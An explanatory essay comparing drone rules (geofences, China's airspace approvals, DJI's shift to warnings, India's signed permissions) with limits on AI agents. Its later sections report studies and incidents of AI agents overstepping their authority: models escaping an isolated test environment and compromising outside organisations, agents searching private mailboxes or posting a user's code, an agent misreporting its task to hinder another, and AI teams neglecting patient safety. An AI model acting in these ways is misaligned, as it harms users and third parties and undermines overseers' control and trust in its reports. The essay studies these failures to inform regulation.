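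Whether the label stays the same depends on the design. If thousands of customers' agents sign with one provider's key, a website learns which provider the customers use but can't tell the agents apart by the signature. Meunier and Major recommend this kind of arrangement and warn that a key tied to one individual could be used to track them. The objection to a permanent identifier for each agent is much stronger. In Drake's registry, an agent's history can stay linked to the same identifier indefinitely, which is as useful for profiling its owner as for checking its reputation. Someone who runs her own agent from her own web address has a similar problem even under Web Bot Auth, because nobody else shares her key.

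Several parties could collect the records. The provider that runs an agent can see what it does with or without a label. The bank in the suitcase example could build a list of shops from their revocation checks, and an auditor's log would contain the traveller's instructions. Websites could also compare identifiers with each other or sell them to data brokers, as some already do with people's browsing data. A reliable label would make this matching easier and more accurate.

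The last premise is true of only some activities. The shop needs the traveller's address to deliver a suitcase and her card details to charge her, so it might learn little from a credential. But she can read an article about a disease or post in a political forum without giving her name, and she would lose that anonymity if her agent had to show a personal identifier. The objection is therefore weak for most purchases and strong for reading and speech. It counts heavily against a rule that every agent must reveal its user everywhere, but gives much less reason to oppose a label that shows only that a visitor is an agent.

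### Ways to reveal less

The bank could give the traveller a different customer number for each shop. The luggage shop would recognise her agent if it came back to return the suitcase, but only the bank could connect her number there with the one the airline had. The FAA's planned session ID for drones was meant to work similarly. Pseudonyms like these protect her better when she reads than when she buys, because shops that have her delivery address can use it to match their records. The bank would also have a full list of the shops she uses, unless it issued credentials that shops could check without contacting it.

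A law could then allow the bank to reveal her name only in response to a legal request. Remote ID already divides information this way between the public and the FAA. A slow reply matters less for a disputed purchase than for a drone in flight, because a shop can investigate the purchase afterwards. A shop under attack can also block a pseudonym without knowing whose it is. The greater risk is that governments will later loosen the conditions for revealing names, as the FAA did with drone owners' details.

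The remaining option is to require labels only for actions with serious consequences. Chan and colleagues proposed something close to this, starting with payments and contacting people. The traveller's agent could look at suitcases without identifying itself and present its credential only at the checkout. Meunier and Major's protocol could support this, because a website can reject an unsigned request and ask the agent to resend it with a signature. A shop could require a signature only at the checkout.

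It is hard to draw the line when harm builds up from many small acts. Ten thousand agents reading a page at once can overload a website, though one would do no damage. A thousand anonymous political posts from the same operator may be a covert campaign, even if each would be ordinary speech on its own. To prevent overload, a website can limit the number of requests from each provider without knowing anything about the users. Covert campaigns are harder to address, because a label that exposed them could also expose people with good reason to write anonymously. A persistent pseudonym, used only on one forum, would let moderators see that a thousand posts came from one source, as long as the operator couldn't easily obtain many pseudonyms.

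Under the current draft, each website decides when to ask for a signature, so a shop could ask for one on every page. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves as agents throughout its store. A government that wanted them to do so only at checkout would therefore have to limit what shops may demand, as well as tell agents what to show.

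## Geofences and permission to fly

Police can use Remote ID to find a pilot who has flown a drone over an airport, but by then the drone is already in the way of planes. Aviation authorities would rather keep drones out of that airspace, and they can do so by law, through the drone's software, or both.

Suppose a surveyor wants to use a drone to photograph a church roof two kilometres from an airport. The outcome depends on the kind of limit that applies there.

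| Limit | What happens at the church | Who can let her fly |
|---|---|---|
| Legal no-fly zone | The drone flies normally, but she breaks the law | The aviation authority |
| Geofence that warns | A message appears on her screen, and she can dismiss it | She can |
| Geofence that refuses | The motors don't start, or the drone stops at the boundary | Whoever controls the software, usually the manufacturer |
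| Permission before each flight | She may fly only after applying and getting approval | An official or an automated system |

Legal no-fly zones and manufacturers' geofences don't always match. A legal zone applies even if the drone's software doesn't include it, and a manufacturer can geofence an area where there is no legal zone. The surveyor may also need permission that her drone can't check.

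A geofence compares the drone's satellite position with a stored map of boundaries, so it fails if the position is false or the map is out of date. CEPA, a think tank that works on European and American policy, notes that manufacturers' maps may also be proprietary, in which case the company decides what goes into them.

### Controlled and open airspace in China

In the Interim Regulations of 2023, China's State Council and Central Military Commission divided the country's airspace into a controlled part, where every drone flight needs approval, and an open part, where most small drones can fly without it. Under Article 19, all airspace more than 120 metres above the ground is controlled. Lower airspace is also controlled over airports, borders, military sites, nuclear facilities, petrol stations, motorways, electrified railways, important historical monuments and many other listed places,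 usually with a margin around them. Air traffic authorities set the exact boundaries, and city governments publish them.

Open areas in cities can be patchy because there are so many petrol stations and railway lines. About 46% of Shanghai's urban area is open, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026), and an official map shows residents these areas in green. Caixin reported that Shenzhen's figure was due to reach 75% in 2026.

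A man who wants to film a factory beside a Shanghai railway at ten on Thursday morning must apply by noon on Wednesday. Under Article 26, the authorities must answer by nine that evening. His application must describe the pilot, the drone, the route, the times, the radio frequencies and his emergency plans. If it is approved, Article 30 requires him to report by nine on Thursday that he is ready, and he can't take off until the authorities confirm. People who fly regularly in a fixed area can get long-term approval, but they must still file each day's plan by noon the day before. Rescue and medical teams can apply 30 minutes before take-off, or at any time if the task is especially urgent.

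The deadlines require officials to answer quickly, but officials can still refuse. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that mainland applicants have described slow replies and refusal rates as high as 90%. One drone owner told The New York Times that officials had approved two of 30 applications, and had kept those flights within ten metres. People who have had trouble are more likely to talk to reporters, so these accounts don't establish a national refusal rate. But the rules do make it easy to refuse a flight, because Article 26 doesn't require officials to give written reasons, as Article 11 does when they deny a company an operating certificate. The government has acknowledged public concern and, to speed up approvals, is studying a "scan-to-fly" system that Shanghai and Nanchang already use.

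Two other articles cover the software limits. Article 32 requires pilots to update their electronic fences before flying. Article 62 requires light and small drones to have "airspace-keeping capability", which it defines as the ability to control a drone's height and horizontal range through technical measures such as electronic fences. The word "control" suggests a warning alone would not be enough. Micro drones don't need this capability, presumably because their class already limits their height and speed.

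Even a careful pilot's geofence can be out of date. Authorities can add temporary controlled airspace with at least 24 hours' public notice for a major event, but only 30 minutes for a military task or an emergency. If a rescue operation closes the area after the man at the factory has updated his drone, his software won't show the closure until it updates again. He would have to learn of it from the public notice or from air traffic staff, whom he must stay in contact with during an approved flight. A hobbyist flying in open airspace isn't in contact with those staff.

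### Human intervention and swarms

A Chinese drone in one of the three smallest classes must meet limits on weight and speed, and Article 62 also requires that a person be able to take control at any time during the flight. A drone may follow a programmed route by itself as long as its operator can interrupt it.

A drone that fails this test could face stricter rules. The medium class has no minimum weight, so a literal reading of the definition would include a two-kilogram drone if nobody could take over control in flight. Its designer would need airworthiness approval, its pilot would need a licence, and it could not use open airspace without permission. It isn't clear that officials apply the definition this way, but manufacturers have a strong reason to include a manual override.

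An override is of little use if nobody is watching the drone. Article 32 separately requires the pilot to follow the drone's movements in real time. The Regulations don't specify how quickly he must be able to react, and a pilot supervising several drones may notice a problem with one of them too late.

Perhaps for that reason, small drones lose their exemption from prior approval when they fly as a swarm. The Regulations define a swarm as several drones that one system controls in parallel, close together and for the same task, while sharing control data. Someone who uses a laptop to fly ten drones in a light show is flying a swarm, so he has to apply by noon the day before, even in open airspace. The definition doesn't cover ten friends who each fly their own drone over a field.

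The same applies to "distributed operation", in which people or terminals at several sites each handle part of controlling a drone. One office might plan the route while another steers. Article 31 also removes the exemption for flights relayed through mobile base stations or the internet, flights over crowds, flights that drop objects or carry dangerous goods, and flights controlled from a moving vehicle. It gives no reasons, but in a swarm one mistake can send many drones off course, and with distributed operation it may be hard to tell who was in charge when something went wrong.

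The Regulations therefore restrict how people control drones as well as where they fly them. A hobbyist can't avoid the swarm rule by using lighter drones or moving to an emptier field.

### Beijing closes its airspace, then bans the drones

Article 19 doesn't limit how much of a city officials may close. On 3 August 2025, Beijing's authorities closed the whole city, as announced in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'* (2025). Even a flight a few metres above a farmyard on the city's rural edge then needed approval, although the national rules don't cover indoor flights.

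A flight ban is hard to enforce because police have to notice the drone and find its pilot. Beijing's May 2026 rules therefore dealt with drones on the ground, ending sales and rentals in the city. ARY News' *China to ban drone sales in capital over security fears* (2026) reports that the sales ban also covered 17 core components. Inside the Sixth Ring Road, which encloses the main urban area, the rules limited storage to three drones or ten components. Existing owners could still carry registered drones in and out of the city. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in UAS Vision's *Beijing Bans Drone Sales as Rest of World Buys Chinese Drones*, called this a "front-end approach" and connected it with uneven enforcement of the earlier rules.

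The May rules still allowed some flying. Schools and universities could obtain drones through approved channels. Wang reported in *Beijing approves new drone regulations* (2026) that the city chose the outlying district of Yanqing for dedicated flight zones. Yanqing's low-altitude flight network covers 168 square kilometres, about 1% of Beijing's area.

Beijing tightened its rules again in September. DIGITIMES's *Beijing municipality bans civilian drones from mid-November* (2026) reports that the revised regulation bans possessing drones and their core components, storing them, or bringing them into the city. The regulation came into force on 15 November and covers about 16,400 square kilometres, according to The Straits Times' *Drone ownership ban comes into force in Beijing over security concerns* (2026). TechSpot's *Beijing now bans owning and storing drones* (2026) describes Beijing as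 the only Chinese city to ban ownership.

Fears about Beijing's airspace had grown in June, when a small plane hit the city's tallest skyscraper. The crash killed the pilot and injured 13 other people, according to CNA's *Beijing to ban drone possession, citing security* (2026). A drone ban would not have prevented the crash, because the plane had a pilot on board.

A possession ban is in some ways easier to enforce than a geofence, because police can act on a drone they find without proving that anyone flew it, and the ban doesn't depend on an accurate map. But it takes drones away from people who would have flown them safely. CEPA considers blanket bans like Beijing's an overreach and prefers drones that identify themselves and a working traffic control system. Beijing's ban is only weeks old, so it is too early to know how many drones remain in the city.

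### Why DJI stopped refusing

In 2013, when few countries had detailed drone rules, DJI introduced geofencing without an order from any regulator. DJI's developer documentation describes a system that combined airspace information with warnings and flight restrictions, and let users unlock some restricted zones.

DJI later replaced the refusals with warnings. The change began in Britain and several EU countries, including France and Germany, in January 2024, and reached more of the EU that June and the United States and the rest of the EU in January 2025 (DJI, 2025). DJI later announced the same change for all its remaining international markets from 17 November 2025. In the United States, the app now shows former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones" and, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, no longer stops users from flying over airports, nuclear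 power plants or wildfires.

DJI gave several reasons. American and European regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade they had not made geofencing compulsory. They had chosen other tools, such as Remote ID and LAANC, an automated American system that approves flights in controlled airspace near airports. A pilot could get instant approval through LAANC and still have to apply to DJI, whose staff reviewed unlocking requests by hand. DJI said the delay was worst for police and rescue services. Around airports, DJI's map also used a worldwide template based on international standards, which didn't always match the FAA's boundaries.

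The complaint about the map is a good reason to correct it, as DJI did by switching to FAA data, but not to stop refusing flights. The double approval is a stronger argument for stopping, because a pilot with the FAA's permission had done everything the law required. But connecting the two systems, so that an approval from LAANC unlocked the drone, could also have solved that problem.

DJI also said that its geofencing had always been for education, not enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with a system that kept drones from taking off. The company, which then faced a possible ban in the United States, denied that American politics had played a part in the change. CEPA attributes the change to concerns about data privacy, but DJI's statements don't mention them.

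Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy". The Day After AI's *DJI Ends Geofencing* reports that he was especially worried about pilots who don't know the airspace rules, and that he said there was "substantial evidence" that the old system had made aviation safer. He recalled the DJI drone that crashed on the White House lawn in 2015, the kind of accident the geofence was later meant to prevent. DJI replied that there was no evidence of increased risk from the European change. It published no figures with that claim, and a year without evidence of harm is weak support if nobody systematically counted near misses.

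Other evidence is also inconclusive. In the week of DJI's change in the United States, The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) pointed to a collision between a DJI drone and a firefighting plane, but an accident that close to the change is weak evidence of its effects. CEPA cites the National Football League's count of 2,845 drone incursions around its stadiums in the 2023 season, when DJI's software still blocked its drones from entering no-fly zones in the United States. The count shows that a large problem remained despite voluntary geofencing, but it doesn't show how many of the drones were DJI's or whether DJI's map covered the stadiums at the time.

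The disagreement depends on how careless pilots respond to a warning. Either kind of geofence will alert a pilot who doesn't know about an airport. Someone determined to fly there can use another make of drone or tamper with the software. The two designs differ mainly for the pilot who sees the message, thinks a short flight is harmless and dismisses it. If many pilots do this, DJI's change has made flying less safe, but if few do, the refusals mostly inconvenienced people who had permission.

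Ricci (2022), then an American law student, had already warned in *No Drone Zones* against relying on manufacturers. Some legal scholars expected them to adopt geofencing to avoid being sued, but Ricci doubted that the whole industry would and wanted the FAA to require it, building on Remote ID. DJI's reversal supports him on this point, because it shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard whenever it likes. DJI did so even on drones people already owned, by offering an update through its flight apps.

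### India's signed permission

India tried to enforce flight permission through the drone's software. Under its 2018 "no permission, no take-off" design, an operator applied through a government website called Digital Sky. If the government approved the flight, the website issued a "permission artefact", a digitally signed file that set out where and when the drone could fly. The drone checked the signature and the terms before starting its motors, and would not take off without a valid file.

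In principle, this solved DJI's double-approval problem, because the approval itself unlocked the drone. It also made forged permissions much less useful, since the drone would reject a file without the government's signature.

Very few drones ever used India's permission system. In ICAO's *Regulatory Update on Unmanned Aircraft System in India* (2022), the Indian government reported that it had provisionally accepted 22 models from 16 manufacturers and registered 41 drones. It had relied on the manufacturers' own declarations that the models complied. With so few drones, we can't tell whether the system would have worked across a country, or how often a fault would have grounded a lawful flight.

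India replaced its drone rules twice in 2021. The industry heavily criticized the first set, issued in March, for its complexity. In August the government adopted the Drone Rules, 2021, which it said were built on trust. Its paper to ICAO describes this as a move from "no permission, no take-off" to "no permission required". Most low-level airspace became a green zone, where drones of up to 500 kilograms can fly without approval up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Pilots need permission from air traffic control in yellow zones, and from both the aviation ministry and the zone's owner in red zones. An online map shows all three zones, and the pilot is responsible for following it.

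The government didn't formally abandon the older design. Vikaspedia's *Unmanned Aircraft* lists it, along with geofencing and a tracking beacon, among features the government could still require with six months' notice to manufacturers. A draft law from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, *The Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025*, would make such a requirement easier to enforce. Section 8 would ban making, selling or flying a drone without the safety and security features the government specifies, unless the drone was exempt. The security features could include software to "ensure authorized manipulation", a phrase broad enough to cover a signed permission before every flight. The government could then bring the system back by publishing a notice, without another law from parliament.

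Drone companies see the bill as a return to the restrictions of early 2021. *Grounding Drones* (Saxena, 2025) reports their complaints about compulsory certification and wider criminal penalties. The Drone Federation of India, an industry group, wants better enforcement of the existing rules instead. It estimates that more than 50,000 operators film illegally from drones and says a grey market for permissions has developed, often involving local officials. A signed file would make fake permissions harder to sell, but it would not stop officials from taking bribes to issue real ones.

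China's activation lock delays one customer when it occasionally fails, but India's design required a valid permission for every take-off. If the website went down on the morning of a crop-spraying job, a farmer who had not already downloaded a permission would have lost the day. A government that wants such a system has to run it as reliably as a payment network, or let drones fly without it in low-risk areas. India dropped the permission requirement across most of the country.

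### Who maintains the map, and who is liable when it is wrong

A geofence is usually copied from a map that someone else drew. In China, air traffic authorities draw the boundaries, a city publishes them, a manufacturer may put them into its software, and the pilot has to download the update. An error or delay at any stage can leave the drone with a different boundary from the one in law. DJI's old airport template could also differ from the legal boundary, since it was the company's approximation of zones the FAA had already defined. The most reliable arrangement is for the authority that draws a zone to publish it in a form that software can read directly. DJI's change in Europe supports this, since it began in countries that already had digital maps meeting the technical standards.

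If a geofence that blocks flights is too large, a roofing company loses a morning's work and complains to the manufacturer. A geofence that is too small endangers airline passengers, who don't know the map exists. A manufacturer that maintains its geofence voluntarily will therefore hear much more about zones that are too large, and has a commercial reason to shrink them or to warn pilots instead of blocking them. An aviation authority has the opposite incentive, because it may be blamed for a collision but loses little by refusing a flight. The Chinese applicants' complaints about refusals fit that pattern.

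A geofence that blocks flights also needs an override, because an ambulance service may have good reason to fly beside an airport. If anyone can use the override, the geofence only warns pilots, but a rescue team can't wait two days for approval. Whoever controls the override therefore has to answer requests at any hour and decide which ones are genuine. DJI did this work although no law required it to, then announced that its unlocking service would close in early 2026. China leaves approval to air traffic authorities, who must decide on an ordinary emergency request at least ten minutes before take-off.

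Pilots carry most of the legal risk when a map is wrong. DJI tells pilots that its airspace data is advisory and doesn't replace official maps. Article 25 of China's Regulations gives whoever organises a flight the main responsibility for its safety. Article 13 requires Chinese manufacturers to recall defective small drones. A badly wrong geofence might count as a defect, but the Regulations don't say so. India's draft law would deal with part of the problem by making the owner or insurer pay a fixed sum after a death or serious injury, whether or not anyone was at fault. The sum for a death would be only 250,000 rupees, and a family seeking more would have to turn it down and take its claim to a tribunal.

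A pilot can reasonably be held responsible for choosing to dismiss a warning, but it is less reasonable to blame him for an error in a map that the law required his drone to carry and that he had updated that morning. A government that makes geofences compulsory should also protect pilots who stay within the official boundaries, and hold whoever introduced the error responsible. Otherwise pilots have to check a second map before every flight, and the geofence saves them no work.

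## Boundaries for AI agents: permissions instead of coordinates

A geofence needs only a drone's position and a map. An AI agent's location hardly affects the harm it could do, since an agent running in a Virginia data centre can empty a bank account in Leeds. The harm depends on which systems the agent can reach and what it can do in them. The nearest counterpart to airspace is therefore a set of permissions granted by several parties.

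### Where someone could draw the line

| Boundary | Who sets it | Who enforces it | Closest drone limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer the agent runs on | Operator or provider | Software that isolates the agent | Geofence that refuses |
| Its tools and accounts | Operator, or an employer's IT department | The service that checks the login | Geofence that refuses |
| A website's published instructions | Website owner | Nobody, unless the agent complies | Geofence that warns |
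| A website's login or block | Website owner | The website, if it recognises the agent | Geofence that refuses |
| A spending cap | Operator or bank | The bank | Geofence that refuses |
| A written instruction to the agent | Operator or provider | Nobody, unless the agent complies | Geofence that warns |
| A law against certain acts | Legislature or regulator | Courts and regulators, afterwards | Legal no-fly zone |

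If the traveller from Leeds installs an agent on her own laptop without restricting it, the agent may be able to open any file she can, including her tax returns. She could instead run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and no access to the rest of the laptop. According to Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026), two Chinese cybersecurity bodies recommended in March that ordinary users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, install it on a virtual machine or a dedicated device. Users can ignore this advice, but once they set up a virtual machine, it blocks the agent's access to their other files.

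Isolation can fail, and instructions cannot replace it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) recounts two incidents that AI companies disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and then reached Hugging Face's systems. In Anthropic's security tests, Claude models were told that real systems were out of reach. Some were reachable, and the models compromised three outside organisations, acting as though everything they could access was part of the exercise.

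Passwords set a firmer limit, because an agent without one can't log in. But a password usually opens more than the job requires. If the traveller gives her agent her email login to find a booking confirmation, the agent can also delete her messages. Kanchi separates technical permission, which means the system won't stop an action, from delegation, which means somebody assigned the work to the agent. The agent oversteps when it changes something through an action that the system permits but the assignment doesn't cover, such as deleting the traveller's messages. Drones have the same gap, since most can physically fly to places where their pilots have no permission to fly them.

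A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, but the file doesn't block them. It is even weaker than the warnings that replaced DJI's flight restrictions, because a drone pilot sees the warning, while an agent may never fetch the file. The owner can do more by requiring a login or blocking agents that the site recognises. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, also suggests separate channels for agents' traffic, so that a service such as Airbnb could close them during an attack without turning away human customers.

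An operator can also limit what an agent does, regardless of where it acts. For example, a bank can enforce a spending cap by declining payments. An instruction such as "don't send anything without asking me" is much weaker if the agent can send without approval, because the limit then depends on the agent obeying it.

### Three tiers of decision in China's Opinions

China's Implementation Opinions of May 2026, as translated by Geopolitechs, sort an agent's decisions into three tiers: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user has the right to know about the decisions an agent makes alone and has the final say over them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists unauthorised actions among the risks that come with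 agents' autonomy and extensive permissions.

The Opinions don't assign specific decisions to tiers. As Geopolitechs points out, this turns ordinary product features into regulatory questions, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers or approve a loan. For the trip to Lisbon, a developer might let the agent compare fares on its own, make it ask before paying, and let only the traveller change her passport details.

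The three tiers resemble China's open and controlled airspace, except that users, not officials, give permission. Officials decide whether a drone may enter controlled airspace, partly to protect people who have no say in the flight. The tiers protect users from their own agents but do little for anyone else. If a user approves a thousand abusive messages to a hotel, her agent has stayed within its authority. Other parts of the Opinions address harm to other people more directly, by calling for safeguards against fraud, privacy violations and automated attacks.

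Users also can't easily have the final say over something an agent has already done. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", ways to void or undo an agent's actions. These could work for a suitcase that a shop will refund, but not for an email that someone has already read. Developers therefore have good reason to require authorisation for anything irreversible and let agents do more of the reversible work alone. If they require authorisation for everything, users may start approving requests without reading them, much as a pilot dismisses a familiar warning.

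### Filing, testing and recall

For sensitive sectors and key industries, the Opinions would have the authorities decide where agents may operate. This is the closest the Opinions come to an airspace map, though it divides uses instead of places. The authorities would then apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions would rely more on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow industry rules. On Geopolitechs' reading, an office assistant might mainly need user authorisation, privacy protection and logs, while a medical diagnosis agent would face much stricter checks.

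Officials would learn about an agent from its filing before it reached users, but the Opinions don't specify what a company must file. Testing an agent is harder than testing a drone because the agent's abilities can change when its provider updates the model or its operator connects a new tool, so test results may be out of date within months. Recall could be easier when a provider runs an agent on its own servers, because it can withdraw a faulty version for everyone at once, while a drone manufacturer has to reach each owner. But nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

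The Opinions can't create penalties, so these duties depend on other rules. Several followed within months, though most are guidance. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that a national standards committee called for strict permission controls throughout an agent's life and security assessments before companies use one. In September the government published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework, which covers agents. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

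Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a "self-discipline" convention on agents in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Its eight measures, which include user protection and stronger security defences, are too general for an inspector to judge whether a particular agent has broken them. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks narrow laws could address typical risks while the products are still changing quickly.

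### What a polygon can settle

A geofence only has to check whether a point lies inside a polygon. Two programs with the same coordinates and map will get the same result, and nobody has to interpret anything.

"Do not give medical advice" is a different sort of limit because whether an agent has broken it depends on the context as well as the words. An agent that copies a dose from a packet for a man writing a leaflet may not be giving advice, but it clearly is if it gives the same dose, even in the same words, to a woman who has just said that her kidneys are failing. Whether an agent has broken "Do not deceive" depends on what information it had and what its reader is likely to conclude.

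A fixed calculation can determine whether a drone would break a coordinate limit, using data available before it moves. A limit that requires judgement depends on meaning and context, and sometimes on consequences that nobody can observe yet. A second AI model could check each action, but its judgement could also be wrong. However, many software limits don't require judgement, and a fixed calculation can check them before the agent acts.

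A payment limit is one of them. If the traveller's bank caps the trip at £400, it can add up the payments and decline any that would take the total over the cap. The limit still leaves a little room for argument about what she meant. Her agent might get a cheaper fare by joining a travel club that is free for a month and then costs £15 a month. No payment breaks the cap that week, but the trip may end up costing her more than £400.

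A ban on contacting strangers takes more work to enforce through permissions. The traveller could define a stranger as anyone outside her address book and have her email service block the agent's messages to them. The agent then couldn't ask a Lisbon hotel about late check-in, but it could still write to a former colleague she would rather avoid. It could also reach people by means other than email. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and let it consult an online forum. The agent posted a reply there containing the user's sensitive code. An account that could read the forum but not post would have prevented this.

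Permissions cannot substitute for a ban on causing harm. Suppose the agent reserves rooms at six hotels, all with free cancellation, while it looks for the best price. Every booking is within its permissions and costs the traveller nothing, but on a busy weekend the hotels may lose other guests. Some people would call that harm, while others would call it sensible shopping. Checking any single booking record would not settle the disagreement, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

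### How often agents exceed their authority

A limit that nothing enforces works only if the agent keeps to it. Zhang and colleagues tested how often agents overstep such limits, using 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent software packages, and left the forbidden actions technically possible. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and extra reasoning made almost no difference.

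In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted malicious instructions. Better defences against attackers would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authority in every combination tested, but they did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. They built the tasks around known failures and included pressures that could lead to new ones. Their results therefore don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them.

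*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher rates. Each of its 648 tasks had a permitted route to success and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In one, an agent had all the contact details it needed to draft a follow-up email, but it also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The most capable of the 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting more data than the job required. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the tasks seldom forced agents to break the rules.

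These rates also don't indicate how agents behave in everyday use. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, and their automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had crossed a boundary.

Cao and colleagues found that more capable agents overstep more, while Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping. In Cao's study, the model with the lowest rate, Llama 4 Maverick, overstepped in 3% of runs but completed 27% of the tasks, so it may have stayed within its limits largely because it got little done. Three of the four models in Zhang's study completed about 95% of tasks, which left little variation to measure, whereas Cao's study included much weaker models. The safest reading is that ability alone doesn't keep an agent within its authority.

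Newer models may behave better. In one of Kanchi's tests, an agent could gain by interfering with another agent's work. Older models interfered in about nine runs out of ten, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did in 100 runs. But the newer models declined mostly because of the harm, not because the work belonged to someone else. They might still overstep when they foresee no harm, for example by tidying a mailbox that the user only wanted them to read.

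Agents may overstep less often if they ask the user first. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. The gap remained after adjustment for the model, the software and the type of task, but agents may simply have asked more often where the limit was easier to notice. The result gives some support to China's middle tier. However, the simulated user in these tests was always available and never tired of questions, and developers cannot expect the same of real users.

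### Making limits crisp by taking access away

Many of these failures would be impossible if the agent lacked access. An agent can't search a manager's mailbox without a login. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think fears of catastrophe from agents are sometimes overstated because people can always impose hard limits, such as credit ceilings, access permissions, quotas on computing power and a way to shut the system down.

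Good evidence supports part of this argument. Kanchi put two agents in a simulated security team, gave each its own incident to resolve and let both compete for the same resources. Software that enforced the division of work blocked every attempt to interfere with the other agent's incident. The other agent's avoidable missed deadlines fell from 14 or 15 in every 40 runs to at most one. In a real incident, an agent that sorted problem reports for Cline, a programming tool with millions of users, shared credentials with the system that released new versions. After attackers took over the agent, an unauthorised version of Cline was released. Separate credentials could have confined the damage to the problem reports.

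But an agent in Kanchi's simulation could still hold back the other agent by misreporting the state of its own task. It was allowed to file the report, so the enforcement software didn't detect the problem. Access limits can reduce the number of ways to cause harm, but they don't show whether an agent uses its remaining permissions honestly.

Strict permissions also make agents less useful. A clinic could make "do not give medical advice" nearly as precise as a coordinate by letting its agent see only the appointment calendar and send only messages that staff had written in advance. The agent then couldn't advise anyone on a dose, but it also couldn't remind a patient to bring her inhaler, and it might send a list of available appointments to a man who wrote that his chest hurt. The clinic could be certain that the rule would be followed, but it would lose most of the reasons for using an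 AI agent instead of an ordinary booking form.

Kanchi also notes that keeping permissions up to date takes work. Companies usually grant access by role and change it slowly, while the tasks that people and agents do may change every hour. Kanchi concludes that no organisation can match permissions to individual tasks at scale. That seems too strong, since the software in the simulation did this using a record of which agent was responsible for what, and a bank could issue a separate credential for each purchase. The difficulty is keeping such a record accurate across a large company where people constantly help with each other's work.

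An operator can use hard limits for large payments and permanent deletion, where a mistake can do serious damage and the limit is easy to define, and rely on instructions for the wording of an email. Some actions, such as advising a patient, are both dangerous and hard to define, so a person may have to check the agent's work before it takes effect.

### Swarms of software

Under China's drone rules, a person must be able to take control of a small drone at any time, and even small drones need prior approval to fly in a swarm. Both rules could apply to AI agents, though neither fits them exactly.

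A pilot who takes control of a drone can land it, but an operator who stops an agent halfway through a task may be left with a cancelled plane ticket and no replacement. A right to intervene therefore requires a way to finish or reverse the work as well as a way to stop it. In Sinocism's translation, China's Opinions call for tools that can detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. Chan and colleagues note that tools for intervening and undoing mistakes are useful immediately, even if few others adopt them, whereas an agent's ID is useless to a website that doesn't recognise it.

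Someone also has to notice that an agent needs stopping. The parcel company with 50,000 sessions a day couldn't have a person watch each one, so it would need software to pick out suspicious sessions and pause them for review. Human control would then depend on how well that software worked.

One of the parcel company's sessions, with its four helper agents, could meet every condition in China's definition of a drone swarm except flying close together, which has no obvious meaning for software.

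There are good reasons to assess a group of agents separately from its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. Because the agents couldn't meet both goals, the results showed which one they had favoured.

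The teams tended to favour cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models. A regulator who tested only single agents could not have predicted how the teams would behave.

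Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's job. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team.

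The study covers only Claude models and tasks with a built-in conflict between goals, and it didn't measure whether teams exceed their permissions. It is strong evidence for testing whole teams, but less so for requiring official approval of every team. Applying the swarm rule literally would also be unworkable, because the parcel company would need approval 50,000 times a day. China lets people who regularly fly drones in a fixed area get long-term approval. A regulator could similarly approve a team's design once, including who or what must check the finished work.

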